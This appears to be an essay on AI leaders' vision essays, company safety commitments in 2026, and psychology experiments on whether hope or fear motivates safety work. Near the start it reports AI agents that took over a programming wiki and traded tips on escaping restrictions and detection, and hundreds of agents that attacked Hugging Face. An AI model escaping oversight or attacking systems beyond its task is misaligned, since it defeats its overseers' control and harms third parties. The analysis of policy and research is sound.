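A similar episode had happened earlier. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about agents that took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used the site to swap tips on escaping restrictions and detection.

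Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and called the technology "hugely positive" for the world. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, saying that the agents were still pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could shut them down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). This is a fair point about the word "singularity" but less reassuring about safety, because an agent without goals of its own can still cause damage by pursuing an assigned goal in ways nobody wanted.

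By December Altman was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", which is hard to reconcile with having been in it since July. Sanders notes that the term has no agreed threshold. That makes the "gentle singularity" forecast hard to test, because a supporter can count any new ability as a sign that the singularity has begun and any ordinary day as a sign that it is gentle. The wish for an uneventful passage is easier to judge. It has not been fulfilled, because hundreds of agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, although nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

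### From hope to pacing

Amodei called a slowdown untenable in January, but in September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow their gains in capability. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the break-in. In 6 to 12 months, he wrote, a group of agents like OpenAI's but more skilled might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

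Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models misbehave in ways worth studying, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument gives safety researchers the reason for urgency that *Machines of Loving Grace* left out.

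The September essay proposes three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

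The third step changes the geopolitical plan of 2024, in which democracies would use their lead until rivals accepted their terms. Amodei still wants to deny China advanced chips, but he now also wants to work with China on safety. This moves him some way towards the position of Tegmark, who had argued that a race nobody could control would have no human winners.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and let the government block risky training. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI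 first.

Amodei's hopeful picture has hardly changed. The September essay opens with cures for most major diseases, faster growth and a renaissance of democracy, and Part 2 opens with his early career in biology. If anything, he has become more definite about timing. In 2024 he put the cures 5 to 10 years after powerful AI, and in September 2026 he wrote that they could come "in the next 5–10 years", which assumes that powerful AI is here or very close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds these openings frustrating because Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The objection is serious, since more time helps only if researchers can use it to solve the problem.

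Altman changed his account of the route even more. In an October interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he said the field had done a poor job of explaining why the possible harm was worth it. People hear that AI may cure cancer someday, he said, and then hear about a future where they have no job and no control over their lives. He called for limits on superintelligence in a statement on X on November 30. Landymore reports that he wrote in a company blog post the same day that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

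A week later, Altman discussed recursive self-improvement on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people if developers allowed it in full was "not super-high", so there would have to be limits on how fast and how far it could go. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to agree on those limits together. He called this a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist", and expects the limits to loosen as people get smarter.

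On the same podcast he predicted an end to the common cold and said AI might design nanobots and space elevators, so he was as optimistic as ever about what AI could achieve. In 2025 he expected the change to be manageable because people adapt to almost anything, but in 2026 he made that conditional on limits that do not yet exist.

### What the companies gave up

The test of each company's sincerity is what it has sacrificed, and Anthropic has sacrificed some time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident had forced the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the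 rate of progress METR estimates, the length of task a model can do grows by about 30% in six weeks.

After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experimental first step. The wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he suggests for the law.

The commitment to outside evaluators is larger but less clear. Nolan reports that in September Amodei promised them the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. The redactions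 in METR's November assessment show that this power matters, although METR was free to say that material had been redacted and to publish its main conclusions.

Some of those conclusions were unwelcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published the review two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. A company that cared only about its share price would have had good reason to keep evaluators like METR out.

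However, Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 in November and sold about $81 billion of shares, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Amodei announced the training delay eleven days after trading began, too late for the news to lower the offering price. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned in September, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

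In its defense, Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads, and that companies can hide training runs far more easily than countries can hide missile silos (Quartz, 2026). This argument explains why Anthropic keeps releasing models, but it could also be used to excuse almost any amount of racing. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead, but he also says that responsible practices attract recruits, so the company recovers part of what it gives up.

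OpenAI's record gives less support to Altman's words. On October 9 it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both accounts. OpenAI says the researchers broke rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests first. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from raising concerns.

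Altman's call for limits has also required little sacrifice from OpenAI so far. Asking governments or competitors to accept a shared limit is much easier than accepting one alone, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. Anthropic passes the test in part because it has made a real but modest sacrifice, while OpenAI has done much less that an insincere company would refuse to do.

Work has also not followed the order Altman set out in 2025, which was to solve alignment first and then provide wide access. OpenAI sells its most capable public models widely although nobody has solved alignment, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that the company could not reliably contain its own agents. Altman could answer that his order applied to superintelligence, which he does not claim to have released, and that developers learn about safety from weaker systems. Amodei makes a similar point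 about current models. This answer works only if a company can recognize superintelligence before selling it. On the December podcast, Altman did rank limits on self-improvement above giving everyone access to new models before companies use them for automated research.

### Programs that cite the essays

If vision essays lead to safety work, some descriptions of that work should cite them as a reason. An essay by Amodei is cited for Anthropic's evaluator program, but that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is about slowing down. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture as a step towards the commitment in the essay. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the ability to evaluate AI. For Anthropic, $1 billion would be a little over 1% of what its share sale raised, but it is still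 a large sum for a new field. The link between the essay and the program is easy to believe because the essay contains a specific promise, which Anthropic carried out through the program within a week.

*Machines of Loving Grace* has led to no comparable safety work. The closest is Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), published six months later, which repeats the image of a country of geniuses in a datacenter and sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. But it argues for the research by citing the danger of deploying systems that nobody understands. Anthropic's AI for Science program, which gives researchers free use of its models, is closer to the biology section of *Machines of Loving Grace*. The program aims to speed up the benefits of AI, which Amodei had expected the market to deliver largely without help.

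Even a program that began soon after an essay and matched its subject might have begun without it. Anthropic was studying interpretability years before October 2024. In September 2026, Amodei said that the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him to slow down.

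## Experiments and surveys on whether hopeful pictures lead to work

Amodei justified his essay by claiming that people need hope as well as fear. Psychologists have tested similar claims on students, online volunteers and people worried about climate change. None of the experiments described here used an essay like his or recruited safety researchers, so applying their results to either takes some guesswork.

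### Imagining an ideal society

The evidence most favorable to Amodei comes from research on utopias. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with 201 Americans. Most first wrote a description of their ideal society, while a control group skipped the writing. Everyone then rated how much they wanted to work for social change, for instance by donating or volunteering. The utopia writers averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale and the control group averaged 4.34, a fairly small difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The utopia writers were also less satisfied with society as it is, and no more inclined to escape into daydreams.

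These were intentions, which people reported within minutes of writing. Each person had also invented their own utopia, so they were bound to like it, but a reader may not like Amodei's or Altman's.

Another line of research points the other way. Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, asked American students to imagine that something they wanted had gone wonderfully well. In three of their four experiments, they compared this with a less rosy way of thinking about the same thing:

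| Students | Positive fantasy | Comparison | Result (fantasy group first) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 women | Being admired in high-heeled shoes | Starting the same way, then doubting it | Systolic blood pressure, a sign of energy: down 1.7 points against up 0.2 | 2% |
| 50 | Winning a $200 essay prize | Imagining that it goes badly | Felt energy: 2.18 against 2.75 out of 5 | 8% |
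| 49, of whom 40 returned | A perfect week ahead | Thinking freely about the week | Felt energy: 2.27 against 3.00 out of 5; how well the week went: 5.74 against 6.57 out of 7 | 16% and 10% |

Kappes and Oettingen argue that people who vividly imagine success enjoy some of it in advance, so they relax as if the work were done. In the fourth experiment, with 80 students, fantasizing lowered students' energy more when it was about something they needed at the time. If essays work the same way, a promise to cure Alzheimer's disease could be most relaxing for the readers who care most about a cure.

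But the samples were small and several results barely reached statistical significance, so larger studies might well find weaker effects. In the experiment on the week ahead, six of the 23 students in the fantasy group did not return, compared with three of the 26 in the other group. The experiments also involved shoes and a $200 prize, which are very different from a career in AI safety.

### Putting the obstacle next to the goal

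Gabriele Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which people first picture the future they want and then the obstacle in their present situation. Picturing the obstacle reminds them that they still have something to do. *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues, 2005) found that contrasting makes people's commitment depend closely on whether they expect to succeed. It had this effect with feared futures as well as hoped-for ones.

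This result implies that readers who think researchers can solve alignment should become more committed when they see how hard the problem is, while readers who think it hopeless may give up. An essay that describes the obstacle would therefore also need to give some reason to believe that people can overcome it.

In another experiment, with 197 Americans, Fernando and Burden's team tested the effect of contrasting a utopia with present society. People who described their ideal society and then their current one wanted to work for change more than control groups who wrote only about their present lives or society. When people described the two in the opposite order, the benefit disappeared. But describing only the ideal society motivated people as much as describing it first and the current one second, which Oettingen's theory doesn't predict. The researchers suggest that people who think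 about a utopia compare it with their own society without being told to.

A picture of the future may help when it makes the present look inadequate and hurt when it makes the goal feel already achieved, which would reconcile the two lines of research. The studies also measured different things. Fernando and Burden's team asked people what they wanted to do, while Kappes and Oettingen looked at energy and, in one case, at how a week turned out, so an inspiring text could improve a reader's intentions while lowering their energy.

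The obstacles in *Machines of Loving Grace* are slow experiments, clinical trials and weak institutions, so if contrasting works on its readers, it should make them want to speed up medicine. The obstacle that matters for safety work, an AI with goals of its own, is in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Someone who read each essay when it came out would get the goal and then the obstacle, as Oettingen recommends, but fifteen months apart instead of a few minutes. Altman's essay should produce the least effort of the three, because he tells readers that they will find the change manageable.

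### Which utopia people work for

The content of a utopia matters too. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues asked people to imagine one of two ready-made futures. One was an ecological city with clean energy and just enough for everyone. The other had "immense energy sources", robots that meet almost every need, and material wealth for all. This second future is close to what Altman describes for the 2030s.

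In the first experiment, with 124 people, neither the green city nor the high-tech city raised the average desire for social change. But the more people liked the green city, the more they wanted to change society and the more likely they were to give part of a $1 bonus to an environmental charity. Liking the high-tech city was not reliably linked to either. In the second experiment, with 288 people, the green city raised intentions to act for the environment compared with both the high-tech city and a control group, partly because people thought ordinary citizens could help bring the green city about.

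The comparison favored the green city because many of the measured outcomes were environmental. If the high-tech city made someone want to study engineering, as it might have, the experiments would have missed it. Still, the researchers suggest an explanation that fits the vision essays well: people expect advanced technology to arrive anyway and see no part in it for themselves. Amodei likewise expected AI's benefits to arrive largely anyway. A programmer who could work on alignment has a part to play, but neither vision essay explains what it is.

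### Hope and fear about climate change

Research on climate change allows a more direct comparison of hope and fear. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, randomly assigned 7,624 American adults who believed in climate change to one of 17 exercises or to a control group. In four of the exercises, with about 375 people each, participants imagined themselves or a fictional character living in either a bad future that people had failed to prevent or a good one that climate action had brought about.

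Imagining oneself in the bad future raised intentions to act more than any other exercise in the study, and it made people angrier and more afraid. Imagining a fictional character in the bad future also raised intentions to act, but neither version of the good future did.

This counts against the idea that a hopeful picture is motivating by itself. But two other exercises give some support to Amodei's claim that people need hope as well as fear. In the second most effective exercise, participants wrote a letter to a child they knew, to be read in 2050, about their efforts to leave a habitable planet. This increased hope, anger and determination together. Participants also had stronger intentions after an exercise adapted from mental contrasting, in which they chose an action and planned how to get past the obstacles. Even the best exercises had small to medium effects, and the study did not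 check whether anyone acted.

Intentions can be a poor guide to effort. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Alarming information about the climate made people 12.1% more willing to share a climate message on social media, the largest gain of all. Participants could then do a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for certain digits, and the researchers paid to plant one tree for each completed page, up to eight. None of the 11 increased the number of trees, and four, including the alarming one, appeared to reduce it.

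The four interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the others increased tree planting. Neither the alarming information nor a message about successful climate movements, meant to inspire hope, was among the five.

In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025), Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues gave 3,055 of the participants, in six countries, a second task in which working took no more time than resting. In each round, people could rest for ten seconds or spend them clicking boxes to earn a larger donation. Half the rounds benefited a climate charity and half a food charity. The alarming information raised the share of rounds in which people chose to work for the climate charity by about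 3% relative to the food charity. This effect did not hold up on a second measure, which used a statistical model to estimate each person's motivation. The hopeful message had no reliable effect on either measure.

This is only indirect evidence about Amodei's essay, because a message about past successes differs from a vision of the future. But the gap between sharing and effort matters whenever people judge an essay by how many read it. Nearly 600,000 people read *The Gentle Singularity*, but that figure is almost no help in estimating how many of them did any work because of it.

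### Messages about AI

Experiments on AI messages have mostly measured how concerned people are. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. The study consisted of three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalization program run by Zurich's universities. Stories of catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

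People can evidently hold two worries at once, so a warning about one danger need not crowd out another. That doesn't establish whether they can take in a hopeful essay like Altman's and stay just as worried. Safety work also depends heavily on how institutions divide their money and attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, notes that the result concerns individuals and leaves the question about institutions open.

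*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not mobilized the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see themselves in the story. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 respondents and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Some of the researchers work for campaigning organizations, so they have an interest in finding a message that works. Their advice is about which fears to raise, and it would suit a campaign for regulation better than an effort to recruit alignment researchers, who need to care about the less familiar dangers too.

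Amodei wanted to give people a clearer picture of the good future, but the danger may be harder to imagine. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (2026), the philosopher Sasha Mudd writes that the people accelerating AI already imagine cured diseases, abundance and escape from Earth in rich detail, but that the catastrophe is much harder for anyone to picture. People can picture the mushroom clouds of a nuclear war, but they hear about "loss of control over superintelligence" in probabilities and technical terms. Mudd takes the idea from Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people can now produce far more than they can imagine. The climate results give this some support, since the most effective exercise made people picture themselves inside the disaster. If Mudd is right, a concrete account of how a loss of control would unfold might help safety work more than another account of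 the diseases AI could cure.

### Why people join and leave

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates since its founding, and that many had joined because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice X." When such candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

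Amodei gives no figures for his claim that people came because of what Anthropic did. A chief executive has reasons to believe that good behavior attracts talent, and candidates may give a new employer a nobler reason than salary. Even if the claim is true, an essay about the future could have made them notice the company, though he doesn't say so.

Amodei's own career is a better example of hope leading to work. He was a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family, and he moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually speed up that work more than anything else could. He then came to see the risks, and by 2016 he was working on them. So hope led him to safety work indirectly, by drawing him into building AI before he recognized the danger. Nielsen worried that some people who start building AI out of hope never turn to safety.

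Danger was also the stated motive in the two most prominent protests by AI company employees in 2026. In July more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, Mudd reports, warned that many people building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within the decade.

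These cases show that fear can move people inside the companies to act, sometimes to their own detriment. They are weak evidence that hope doesn't, because a protest is about what is wrong. Someone who stays in a difficult research job for years because they want to see cancer cured has no reason to write an open letter about it. Signing a letter also takes much less effort than doing research, and the climate experiments found that what increases one kind of action may not increase the other.

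### A direct test

Researchers could test Amodei's claim directly by recruiting people able to do safety work, such as graduate students in computer science, and randomly assigning them to read a hopeful text, a text about risks, both, or something neutral. Excerpts from *Machines of Loving Grace* and *The Adolescence of Technology* would work well because Amodei wrote both, so readers' opinions of him would affect each group equally. All four readings should take the same time, given what happened with the trees. The group that reads both should get the hopeful text first, as mental contrasting requires.

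The main outcome would be whether participants applied to a safety research program in the next six months. Researchers could also offer everyone an optional task, such as checking records of AI agents' work for signs of deception, and count the hours each person spent on it. If Amodei is right, people who read both texts will do more than people who read only about the risks. Comparing the hopeful text with the neutral one would not test his claim, because he never said that hope alone was enough.

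The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose 10% of those who read only about risks would apply, and adding the hopeful text raised this to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, the study would need about 700 people in each of its four groups, or 2,800 in all. If the share rose only to 13%, each group would need about 1,800.

Researchers should also record applications for jobs that make AI more capable. If the hopeful text increased these more than it increased applications for safety work, safety researchers could face a harder problem even if there were more of them.
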